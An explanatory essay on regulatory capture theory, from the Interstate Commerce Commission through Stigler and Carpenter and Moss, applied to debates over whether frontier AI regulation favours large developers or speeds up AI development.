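# Regulatory capture and whether AI regulation speeds up the AI industry

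## What regulatory capture and acceleration mean

Regulatory capture occurs when a government agency set up to oversee an industry comes to serve that industry instead of the public. Scholars have argued about it since the middle of the twentieth century, at first over American railroads and later over airlines, broadcasters, banks and oil drilling. Artificial intelligence has added a worry about acceleration, meaning that government involvement with AI companies, even in the name of safety, will make the most capable systems arrive sooner. Either can happen without the other, and with new AI oversight bodies under discussion in the United States and Europe in 2026, it matters which one a critic means.

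### What an agency needs from the firms it oversees

A regulatory agency is a public body with legal power over private firms in some field. A legislature grants that power through a statute that sets out the agency's purpose and its tools: writing binding rules, granting or refusing licences, inspecting firms, ruling on individual cases and imposing penalties. The legislature can later widen the agency's powers, cut its budget or abolish it, and courts can overturn the agency's decisions.

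*The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952) traces this process at the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated American railroads. Congress created the ICC in 1887, after the Supreme Court had struck down the states' attempts to control railroad monopolies. Farmers and merchants angry at high and uneven freight rates had pressed Congress to act. The railroads and the courts kept the Commission weak for two decades, until 1906, when Congress gave it the power to set maximum rates.

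An agency like this needs information, and the firms have most of it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article that opposes new AI statutes, says agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists. It cites a 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office on a severe shortage of federal staff who know AI, which the office attributed partly to uncompetitive pay. The article adds that even expert staff lack information that only the firms have, such as how they adjust a system once people are using it. So officials ask the companies, which have a stake in the answer. Agencies also recruit from these companies, because that is where the skilled people work.

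The third need is political peace. Huntington argued that an agency survives only while its supporters outweigh its opponents, since it has to defend its statute, budget and independence every year. The general public makes a poor ally over the long run. Texas Politics, a University of Texas teaching site, uses electricity prices as an example. A few dollars a month matters little to a household, but the same decision is worth millions to the utility, so the utility will turn up at every hearing.

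### The agency that grows old

After the First World War, the ICC's support shifted from merchants and farmers to the railroads. Merchants lost interest because the Commission had ended the worst of the rate discrimination, and farmers were losing political influence as the cities grew. The railroads had accepted regulation, and they backed the Commission when it turned to them for support. When the president proposed nearly identical reorganisations of several commissions in 1950, railroad witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13 while letting those for the trade and power commissions stand.

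The Commission's friendship with the railroads hurt their competitors. In 1932 the Commission reported "substantially no demand" for regulating truck charges to protect shippers. Demand for regulation came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted a floor under their rivals' prices. The Commission endorsed regulation anyway, and Congress extended the Commission's authority to trucks in 1935 and to inland barges in 1940.

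The political scientist Marver Bernstein generalized from such histories in a 1955 book, likening an agency to an organism that passes from gestation through a vigorous youth to maturity and old age, by which time it mostly protects the firms it regulates. *After "the regulatory moment" in comparative regulatory studies*, which reworks the early stages of the model, credits Bernstein with the life-cycle analogy. Bernstein knew that the evidence was weaker than the analogy suggested. In 1961, he complained in *The Regulatory Process* that the idea of industries capturing their regulators had gained credence "partly by repetition", and that hardly anyone had published an in-depth study.

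Unlike ageing, capture may also be reversible. In Weingast's (1978) model, producers dominate an agency once its work stops influencing how people vote, but the agency can recover when voters take up the issue again. If that is right, an agency's age matters less than how many people pay attention to it.

### Defining capture

Writers use the word "capture" for quite different things. Reiss (2014) applies it to any extremely close relationship between regulators and industry, whether or not the closeness does harm. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's 1971 article, the usual reference for the theory, never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

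The economist Ernesto Dal Bó defined regulatory capture in a broad and a narrow sense in a 2006 review that *Law Proofing the Future* quotes. In the broad sense, capture is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, so a tariff or tax break won by lobbying would count. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies meant to control them. Neither sense fits AI very well, because the broad one covers nearly all interest-group politics and the narrow one, read literally, excludes any industry in which several companies compete.

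*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives a more workable definition. Regulation is captured when, as written or as applied, it "consistently or repeatedly" shifts from serving the public to serving the firms it covers, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This can happen in a legislature or an agency, and by any method. The requirement of industry intent and action matters most, because it separates capture from several things that look like it.

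Regulatory capture can happen through bribery, but this is probably uncommon. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think that buying influence outright is the exception in the United States, and that unspoken bargains over campaign money or a later job are more typical. Firms may not need even these bargains if officials come to see the world as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. An inspector who takes money once to pass one factory is corrupt, but a single bribe does not show that regulation has shifted consistently or repeatedly toward the industry's interests.

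Capture can be hard to tell apart from honest agreement. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers cited this as a classic case of established stations shutting out rivals. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of this in the historical record. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision. Safety regulation can also look like collusion. Bernstein noted that no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine, so the regulator and the company may want the same thing. A firm may still want to spend less on safety than the public would choose.

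An industry can also benefit from regulatory failures that it did nothing to cause, such as mistakes or bureaucratic drift, or because elected politicians wanted it to benefit. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, became a common example of capture. Christopher Carrigan's study in the same volume finds that the industry did influence the agency, but also that voters and legislators had pushed it to favor the industry and given it potentially incompatible aims.

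### What it takes to prove it

Carpenter and Moss set a standard of proof to match. Anyone alleging capture should:

- state what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry acted, and meant, to bring the shift about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

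Most allegations fall short on the last of these. For generations, scholars have quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the ICC's abolition because the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records one interested observer's prediction and is not evidence of what the Commission later did. Showing that someone gained from a regulation also proves little. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so, as the economist Roger Noll warned, a search for beneficiaries is almost certain to succeed.

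Huntington's case against the ICC is stronger evidence of capture than Olney's letter. Congress had declared a policy of "fair and impartial regulation of all modes of transportation", which gives a standard for the public interest, and the Commission's rulings on barge and coastal shipping rates departed from it. The railroads' own association also helped draft the trucking law. It is still uncertain how far railroad pressure, rather than habit and slow procedure, produced the individual rate decisions.

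Under this standard, a company can escape the charge of capture by leaving no paper trail. Carpenter and Moss concede that they may miss real cases, but argue that over-diagnosis is currently the more common error. That seems a fair position for historians with archives to search. A legislator designing an agency cannot wait for proof of intent, and can reasonably guard against capture on much weaker evidence than it would take to prove that capture had occurred.

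### Strong, weak and corrosive

Capture comes in degrees, and the right remedy depends on the degree. Suppose a regulation has benefits B and costs K, and capture causes a loss C. Capture is weak if C is less than B − K, so that the public still gains from the regulation, and strong if C is greater than B − K. This leaves out a refinement for how large a surplus makes a rule worth having.

Suppose a limit on factory dust brings health benefits worth 10 at a cost of 4. If the industry gets inspections relaxed and the benefits fall by 2, the public still keeps a surplus of 4. This is weak capture, and scrapping the rule would make things worse. An example of strong capture would be a licensing rule that shuts every newcomer out of a trade and costs customers more than its protection is worth to them. Abolishing or replacing that rule would be better than keeping it. Documented cases of strong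 capture are scarce. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' entry into the market, the closest American example, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove.

The test measures damage rather than the industry's influence. Even if firms dictated every line of a rule, the capture would still be weak if the public benefited overall.

In corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened, delayed or removed, rather than acquiring rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss's examples of plausible corrosion include preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the lenders they supervised. Carpenter and Moss judge that such pressure is now considerably more common than attempts to build barriers to entry. Richard Posner,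 the judge and legal scholar, argues in the same volume that "capture" has lost its meaning because firms today mostly want to weaken regulation, not control it. Carpenter and Moss, the volume's editors, keep the term but broaden it. Deregulation, the traditional remedy for capture, does not fix strong corrosive capture, because the public needs a better regulator to replace the weakened one.

### Acceleration

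An industry accelerates when it reaches a given level of capability or output earlier than it would have without a government action. If it gets there at T₁ and would otherwise have got there at T₀, the acceleration is T₀ − T₁, which is negative if the action delayed the industry.

Nobody can observe T₀, and most careless claims about regulation and growth overlook this. Huntington describes a tremendous expansion of American trucking during the decades when, by his account, the ICC favoured the railroads. Trucking may still have grown more slowly than it would have under an impartial commission. Decline is just as hard to interpret. The coastal shipping fleet fell from 235 vessels in 1939 to 78 at the end of 1949, but Huntington blames the war and railroad competition as well as the Commission. Bernstein, who had decades of records to work from, thought it extremely difficult to establish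 a causal link between an agency's policies and the condition of its industry.

The comparison also needs a stated baseline, because "without the action" seldom means without any law. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that negligence and product liability already cover most harms from AI. If so, a statute that replaced unpredictable lawsuits with a fixed safety standard might speed companies up, even if it would slow them down compared with no legal risk at all. The result also depends on what is being accelerated. A government contract that spreads existing AI models through the civil service raises output at once. Whether it advances frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the few companies that build them) depends on what the companies do with the money.

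Some government actions are designed to restrain an industry, such as bans, price caps, and tests that a product must pass before sale. Others promote it, such as subsidies, government purchases of the product (procurement), faster approval of the permits firms need to build, and liability shields that limit what injured people can recover in court. Posner's *Theories of Economic Regulation* groups taxes and subsidies with controls on prices and entry. This grouping suits a theory of who gets what from the state, but it obscures the difference between restraining an industry and promoting it, which matters for whether regulation speeds the industry up.

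Regulation can both restrain and promote an industry, and Bernstein thought the distinction might disappear where technology is untested and changing fast. He suggested that banks accept supervision partly because federal approval helps them attract business. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) likewise lists intellectual property law and standard-setting among the regulatory structures that can expand a market. The type of regulation therefore does not determine its effect on the industry. A safety test restrains the firm that has to take it, but may still speed up the industry if customers buy more readily afterwards.

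### Why the two questions come apart

Capture is a claim about whose interests steer the rules, and acceleration a claim about dates. All four combinations are possible.

| | Industry slower than it would have been | Industry faster than it would have been |
|---|---|---|
| **Captured agency** | Established firms obtain rules that hold back rivals, as the railroads did against barges and trucks on Huntington's account | Firms get a costly safeguard dropped and expand sooner, as lenders freed from state mortgage laws might have done |
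| **Uncaptured agency** | Officials make firms wait for the public's sake, for instance by requiring safety tests before sale | Official approval makes a product trusted, as with bank supervision, or a drug regulator whose verdict doctors rely on |

The bottom right-hand corner, where regulation speeds up an industry without capture, surprises people most. Depositors cannot audit a bank themselves, so if an honest supervisor does it, more people deposit their savings. Banking then grows even though no banker has skewed the rules in the industry's favor.

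For AI, the top-left corner is the doubtful one. Rules that protect incumbents, the firms already established in a market, earn them rents, which are profits that come from the protection. In trucking and shipping, keeping others out meant fewer trucks and ships. But where a few incumbents do all the frontier work, shutting out small entrants might barely slow that work, and the rents could pay for more research. Alternatively, incumbents might put in less effort because they face less competition.

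## The case that regulators come to serve the industry

Rules that keep competitors out raise the profits of existing firms, so those firms have good reason to want them. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, went further and treated regulation as something an industry buys from politicians. He argued that industries, "as a rule", acquire their regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He expected exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, to be rare.

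Huntington and Bernstein had already described agencies that favoured their industries. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, wanted a general reason to expect this. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, trace the idea to an earlier study in which Stigler and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulation had lowered electricity prices. This raised the question of why a policy that fails at its stated purpose should survive.

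### What an industry can get from the state

A government can force people to pay or to stop trading, which no company can do. Stigler listed four ways an industry might use that power.

The simplest favor an industry can get from government is a subsidy. American airlines had collected $1.5 billion in air-mail subsidies by 1968, some of it for planes that carried no mail. But subsidies attract new companies, which then claim a share. Stigler used this to explain why oil refiners wanted limits on imported oil rather than cash. The limits cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry just as well, but the refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

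Control over entry avoids that problem. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline (a major long-distance carrier) since it was created in 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed interstate carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,933 in 1966, while the freight they carried grew enormously. Stigler noted that applicants still filed more than 5,000 applications for new certificates each year.

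An industry may also ask for limits on substitutes. Butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, and building unions used building codes against materials that saved labour. Finally, an industry may want officials to fix prices, because barring newcomers does not keep prices up if existing firms can expand, as a licensed trucking company can by buying another truck.

These benefits come with drawbacks for the industry. Procedure is slow and expensive, and the political process lets outsiders into the discussion. It also gives small firms more influence than they have in the market. Under the oil import scheme, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms. It conflicts with the common assumption that regulation always favours the biggest company.

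### Why the public does not outbid the industry

A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can supply both. It can give money, raise funds, find jobs for party workers and campaign among its own members. Stigler suspected that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so a business can reward a congressman by hiring his law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

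The public could in principle outspend the industry, since it usually loses more than the industry gains. Suppose an import limit costs each of 10 million households $12 a year, or $120 million in all. Six producers gain $15 million each, or $90 million in all, and the other $30 million is waste. If the producers together spend $12 million a year defending the limit, each pays $2 million to protect $15 million.

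The households could match that with $1.20 each, and each would save $12 if they won. But one household's $1.20 makes no visible difference, and the household would get the lower price anyway if the others paid. Just finding out that the limit exists might take more than $12 of someone's time. The six producers are also tempted to let others pay, but they can easily see who has not contributed. Stigler admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups overcome this temptation. He suggested, only as a plausible conjecture, that more concentrated industries can invest more in getting legislation.

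Elections do not solve the problem, because voters cannot decide on a single policy such as the oil import quotas. Stigler thought the public would have rejected the quotas in a direct and informed vote. Instead, voters choose a representative every few years, based on all the issues together. A representative who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten groups determined to elect someone more obliging, and could not count on support from voters who had never heard of the favours.

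### Stigler's tests

Stigler tested the theory on two sets of American state laws. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads, mostly on short routes. If railroads shaped the limits, the limits should have been strictest in states where rail freight travelled short distances. States with many farm trucks should have been more lenient, because farmers were powerful. Stigler also included the share of roads with a good surface, since the public would worry about heavy trucks breaking up bad roads.

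The results mostly fit Stigler's predictions. States where the average rail haul was 100 miles longer had weight limits about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and about 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks. The three factors together accounted for half the variation between states in the four-wheel limits and a quarter in the six-wheel limits. Stigler called all three statistically significant, but the road-surface result for six-wheel trucks has a t-value of 1.15, well short of the usual threshold of about 2. The rules in Texas and Louisiana were more direct evidence, since both states allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

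Carrigan and Coglianese describe a rival explanation, which they credit to Daniel Carpenter. In thinly populated states, goods travel farther by rail and heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety might allow heavier trucks there. Stigler's figures are consistent with both explanations. The station rule in Texas and Louisiana is harder to explain away, since passing a second station does not make a truck do more damage to the road.

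The licensing test was weaker. Stigler took 11 occupations, from barbers to embalmers, and checked whether states licensed an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities, and so presumably better organised. Only nine of the 22 coefficients were significant, all in the direction the theory predicts, and Stigler called the results "not robust". Veterinarians' customers were livestock farmers, who could organise too, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later.

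Stigler also compared occupations and found that licensed professions had an average income of $8,741 in 1960, against $5,768 for unlicensed ones. He read this as a sign that well-paid groups can obtain licences, assuming they had also earned more before licensing. But the licences could have raised their incomes. Carrigan and Coglianese add that states acting for the public would also license a trade earliest where many people practised it and many customers used it.

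Carpenter makes a broader objection in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues. Stigler held that one should deduce a law's true purpose from its effects, but Carpenter showed mathematically that the effects do not necessarily reveal the purpose. Even a perfectly neutral regulator has more data on firms it has dealt with for years, so it can approve their products with less doubt. This gives older firms a lasting advantage that nobody intended. Carpenter and colleagues found that this model fitted the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration far better than Stigler's did.

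### Why capture is usually partial

Economists soon dropped the idea that an industry gets everything it wants. In 1976 Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, developed a mathematical version of the theory in which a politician wants support from both consumers and producers. The politician sets a price between the competitive price and the one a monopolist would charge.

Suppose, for example, that customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and the product costs nothing to make. A monopolist would charge $50 and earn $2,500. Cutting the price to $45 costs the industry only $25, while consumers gain $262.50, so a politician can win considerable goodwill from consumers at little cost to the industry. Near the competitive price of zero, the politician has the opposite incentive. Raising the price to $5 gives the industry $475 and costs consumers $487.50. Because the industry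 is better organised, the politician may well gain more support from it than he or she loses from consumers.

In 1983 Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, focused on the waste in such transfers. At a price of $5, consumers in the same market lose $12.50 more than the industry gains. At $10 the gap is $50, so doubling the price quadruples the waste. As the favour grows, the losers therefore have more reason to resist, while each extra dollar they lose brings the winners less. Competition between pressure groups should then limit the most wasteful favours, even if no politician cares about the public interest.

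In a 1991 model, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole separated the agency from the legislature, which knows less about the firm's costs than the firm does. For example, a legislature might cover a utility's costs, which could be either $60 million or $100 million. Without proof that costs are low, it has to pay $100 million or the service might stop, so a low-cost firm keeps the extra $40 million. The agency sometimes finds that proof. It can hide proof but cannot invent it, and the firm would pay the agency up to $40 million to hide it.

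The payment could be a future job, or some other favour worth less to the official than it costs the firm. If each dollar the firm spends is worth only 25 cents to the agency, a firm willing to spend $40 million can make an offer worth only $10 million. The legislature can beat that offer by paying the agency slightly more each time it reports proof that the firm's costs are low. It can also design the utility's contract so that a low-cost firm gains less from hiding its costs, although this weakens the firm's reason to cut them. Either way, the threat of capture leaves the public worse off, even if nobody ever takes a bribe. With an AI developer, the hidden fact might be a worrying test result instead of a low cost, and the argument would be much the same.

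### Influence without a bargain

In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a form of influence that, unlike those in the models so far, needs no exchange of favours. She called it information capture. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may overturn the rule if officials ignored an important one. A company is free to send thousands of pages of technical material. Officials spend their time working through it, and groups with small budgets cannot keep up, so the company dominates the discussion without hiding anything.

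Kwak argued that regulators can come to share an industry's views through "cultural capture", because people more readily accept a view from someone they see as a member of their own group, higher in status, or part of their social circle. A bank supervisor might then sincerely adopt the bankers' opinion of a new product. The same could easily happen in AI, where officials and company researchers often come from the same small field.

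It is difficult to test whether an official's belief is sincere. Karthik Ramanna, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, points out that an official who goes easy on tobacco companies may simply think that adults should be free to smoke. Anyone who calls this capture must already have decided what the public interest is. This objection is serious, but it is weaker where a statute sets the standard for judging the public interest, as it did for the ICC.

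Regulation can bring together people who want it for opposite reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle's example comes from the American South, where Baptists campaigned openly for a ban on Sunday liquor sales and bootleggers quietly supported it because it left them as the only sellers. Susan Dudley, who formerly ran the White House office that reviews regulations, applies this to Amazon's support for a higher minimum wage, which would hurt its smaller competitors more than Amazon. For AI, the Baptists would be researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootlegger would be a large developer that expects the rules to hurt its rivals more than itself, though one company could be both. Cass Sunstein, another former head of that office, points out that the presence of a bootlegger does not make a rule bad.

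### The argument applied to frontier AI

Critics of AI regulation have taken up Stigler's argument, often using his own examples. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) opens with the airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses the AI developer Anthropic of using fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, shutting out startups and open-source models. Reason, a libertarian magazine, made a similar argument in 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

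The economic argument depends on fixed costs, which do not grow with a company's sales. Suppose a law requires every developer to hold a licence and pass yearly audits, which costs each one $20 million a year. Suppose also that both companies below earn a profit of 20% on revenue before the law takes effect. All the figures are invented.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $40 million |
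| Profit before the law | $4 billion | $8 million |
| Cost of licence and audits | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 50% |
| Profit after the law | $3.98 billion | loss of $12 million |

The small developer closes. If several others like it close and customers who spent $200 million a year with them move to the large developer, the large developer earns another $40 million in profit, twice what the law costs it. It gains from the law overall if it picks up more than $100 million in sales, or half a percent of its revenue.

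A developer gains more from a rule that copies what it already does. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, a developer that already spent $18 million on them would pay only $2 million more. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a commentator's newsletter, warns that federal audits would turn Anthropic's internal practices into a standard, and that every competitor would have to adopt it or leave the American market.

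How much a fixed compliance cost protects incumbents depends on the other costs of competing. A company that has to spend $1 billion to train a frontier model is unlikely to give up because compliance adds $20 million. The fixed-cost argument is therefore weak for rivals at the frontier, but much stronger for small firms and for developers who give their models away and have little revenue to pay auditors. A law could exempt developers below a certain size. Licences are a greater threat to competition than audits, because an official can refuse one to a company that is able and willing to pay, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did.

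Miller writes in *Anthropic Armageddon* that small firms are more likely than established laboratories to make the next breakthroughs. If so, what Miller calls a "protective moat" around the incumbents would slow progress as well as raise prices.

Concentration in the AI industry strengthens the political side of the case because, on Stigler's reasoning, a few companies can organise far more easily than thousands. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant suppliers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build their products. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, told a conference in September 2026 that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and risked an oligopoly in control of policy. Lonsdale is also an investor in Anthropic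 and said he was proud of it, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* (2026). His criticism deserves some extra credence because he would share in the profits from any such oligopoly, although he has other technology investments too.

Some supporters of regulation share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* objects that industry set, or helped set, many of the safety standards at the British and American AI safety institutes. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced models.

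In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) objects to the word "capture", arguing that big business already has custody of AI regulation "as the father of the regulations". R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* suggests that this comes about because lawmakers under pressure to act depend on the firms for expertise, much as agencies do.

Carney's version is closer to Stigler's theory than to Bernstein's life cycle. Carpenter and Moss would still call it capture if the industry intended the result. The difference between Stigler's and Bernstein's accounts matters mostly for remedies. If the firms draft the statute, limits on where officials may work after leaving government come too late. *Law Proofing the Future* goes further and proposes relying on existing general laws, which no AI company helped write.

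These writers show that large developers could gain from safety rules, but not that the prospect of gain explains the rules or a particular company's support for them. A developer that feared its own technology might ask for much the same law.

### Deregulation, and rules that industry fought

Events within a decade cast doubt on Stigler's theory. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States abolished much of its control over entry and prices in airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications. If incumbents had acquired those rules and profited from them, they should have been able to keep them.

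Peltzman describes his own experience of the trucking case in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues. In 1971 he sat on a government committee that wanted more competition in freight. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned everyone involved to the White House and told them to stop, because nearly every member of Congress had truckers and a union branch in their district. The plan died, as Stigler would have predicted. But in 1975, as president, Ford made the same reform his economic advisers' top priority, and within five years Congress had enacted the committee's whole agenda.

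Peltzman attributes the reversal to inflation, which made falling freight prices attractive to politicians, and to the billions Congress was spending on bankrupt railroads. Becker's model can accommodate this, since the waste had grown until the losers fought back. But the explanation came after the event, and the theory did not predict when the truckers' lobby would collapse.

Rules that an industry opposes are an even clearer problem for this argument. Sunstein lists several from his time in government, including a 2014 requirement for rear-view cameras in new cars. Carmakers fought it strenuously, and officials expected it to cost more than $600 million a year. He says regulators adopted the rules because they believed the rules would do more good than harm, but he was one of those regulators and has an obvious interest in saying so. Carpenter's example is harder to dismiss. The drug companies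 that stood to gain most from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both "tooth and nail".

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) suggests that capture is more likely where a government sets prices and controls entry than where it regulates health, safety or the environment. Peltzman argues instead that industries usually resist a new regulator but play a large part in what it does once it exists. If so, Stigler's theory is a better guide to how an established agency will behave than to why it was created. AI safety rules are a form of health and safety regulation, though a licensing system would also control entry.

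According to the Economic Security Project, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut down its most capable models worldwide in June 2026, three days after their launch. That is harsh treatment for a company supposed to have captured its regulators. A defender of the theory could reply that some rival must have gained from the shutdown. Noll's warning about searching for beneficiaries applies here, so a fair test requires naming the expected winner beforehand.

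## The case that state involvement speeds up frontier AI

Some critics argue that government involvement, including safety regulation, will bring the most capable AI systems sooner. They describe at least six ways this could happen, which rest on very different assumptions. Regulatory capture need not have this effect, because an agency can favour large AI developers without speeding them up. Several writers who warn strongly against regulating AI do not expect regulation to speed up AI overall.

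### Approval that reassures buyers

Official approval could attract customers to AI developers, as supervision attracts them to banks. A hospital that cannot judge a model's safety may buy the model sooner once a public body has tested it, partly because the hospital has less to fear from lawsuits. Investors may also prefer settled rules to the risk of a sudden ban after an accident. More sales and investment would give developers more money for their next models. Some people argue for more safety work on the same grounds, saying that businesses adopt AI sooner when they can trust it.

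Official safety reviews can speed up frontier AI by increasing sales, but only if doubts about safety, rather than price or usefulness, are keeping customers away. Customers must also believe the official verdict, and the extra revenue must exceed the cost of the review and go into more capable models. A developer that already has more money than it can spend on available chips would gain very little.

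Critics of AI regulation seldom argue that state involvement speeds up frontier AI, and some supporters of regulation expect it to slow development. A commenter replying to *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a 2023 forum post, thought the European Union's draft AI Act was so convoluted that it would make small startups riskier to invest in and move resources from building models to audits. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that some policies would reduce risk without speeding up or slowing down innovation much.

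### A regulator told to keep the country ahead

Some agencies have a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. Officials with both duties have a reason to put promotion first, because they can point to a national lead in AI more easily than to an accident that safety testing prevented. Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that governments tend to put promotion first even without a formal mandate. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, while governments benefit immediately from military strength and from favours to organised groups.

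*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), a set of very short stories by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, includes one about a new safety agency that controls access to large amounts of computing power. The agency keeps refusing a small group that wants to run a harmless experiment on how models work inside, while large AI labs and defence contractors get approval by filling in a web form. A character explains that regulators probably see those companies as "national assets" and wrote the rules around the requests such companies tend to make. 1a3orn presents the stories as illustrations of patterns rather than as predictions.

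The regulation 1a3orn describes would fail to slow the largest developers, but that alone would not speed them up. A lab whose every request is approved moves as fast as it would have without the regulation. It would move faster only if chips were scarce and it received those refused to a smaller group, or if officials also began helping it with permits and contracts.

Both 1a3orn and Tabarrok cite the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. They say that oil and gas projects have exemptions that many renewable energy projects lack, so a law won by environmentalists now hinders clean power. The commenter tlevin replied that Tabarrok would have to show that such failures are a better guide to AI than successes like the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol. Neither writer attempts this comparison.

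### Officials who decide they need the technology

Campaigners for AI regulation usually have to argue that AI is extremely powerful. Officials may accept that claim and conclude that their own country should build AI first. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that if campaigners convince the US government that AI holds the key to the future, the government "will drive research and development for military purposes", as it has with every powerful new technology for a century.

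Landau-Taylor cites what happened when the same people warned the technology industry. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI lab DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by an institute devoted to the dangers of AI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference on the subject and helped found OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked leading campaigners whether their warnings might inspire people to speed up the research. By his account, they agreed that this was entirely plausible but did not seem very interested in the question.

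These histories make it plausible that warnings about AI attract people to build it. They do not show how much later the labs would have appeared without the warnings, and they concern entrepreneurs looking for an opportunity, not government officials. Landau-Taylor himself notes that people in 2013 expected an "arms race" between countries, but the one that followed was between American companies. He does not examine any cases to support his claim about how governments behave.

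A 2023 forum post, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, made a narrower version of the argument. It warned that intelligence agencies would hear points about capabilities "ten times louder than danger-related points", so a campaigner who describes AI systems that could hack everything may be advertising those systems to the agencies. The author later noted that the post no longer fully reflected their views.

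Some US officials argue for moving fast on AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a Manhattan Project-style programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite pursue the goals people intend.

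*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what a government must believe for a race to superintelligence to make sense. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, and the government must expect it to give the first country that has it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, AI capability would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the leading country would need a way to defeat the other side's nuclear deterrent. Governments must also be rational and understand all this.

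Without defending these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts them should not want to race. They give three reasons: a rival that foresaw its own defeat might attack first, an AI able to overpower a great power's army could also overpower its makers, and whoever controlled the AI could escape democratic checks at home. They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma.

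Invented scores can show how a trust dilemma differs from a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries each score 4 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone scores 3 and leaves the other with 0. This is a trust dilemma, because each country does best by matching what it expects the other to do. If racing alone scored 5, each would race whatever it expected of the other, which is the prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, the pace of AI development depends on what officials believe about the other country. Government involvement would therefore speed up AI if it raised suspicion, but could slow it down if it let each side check on the other.

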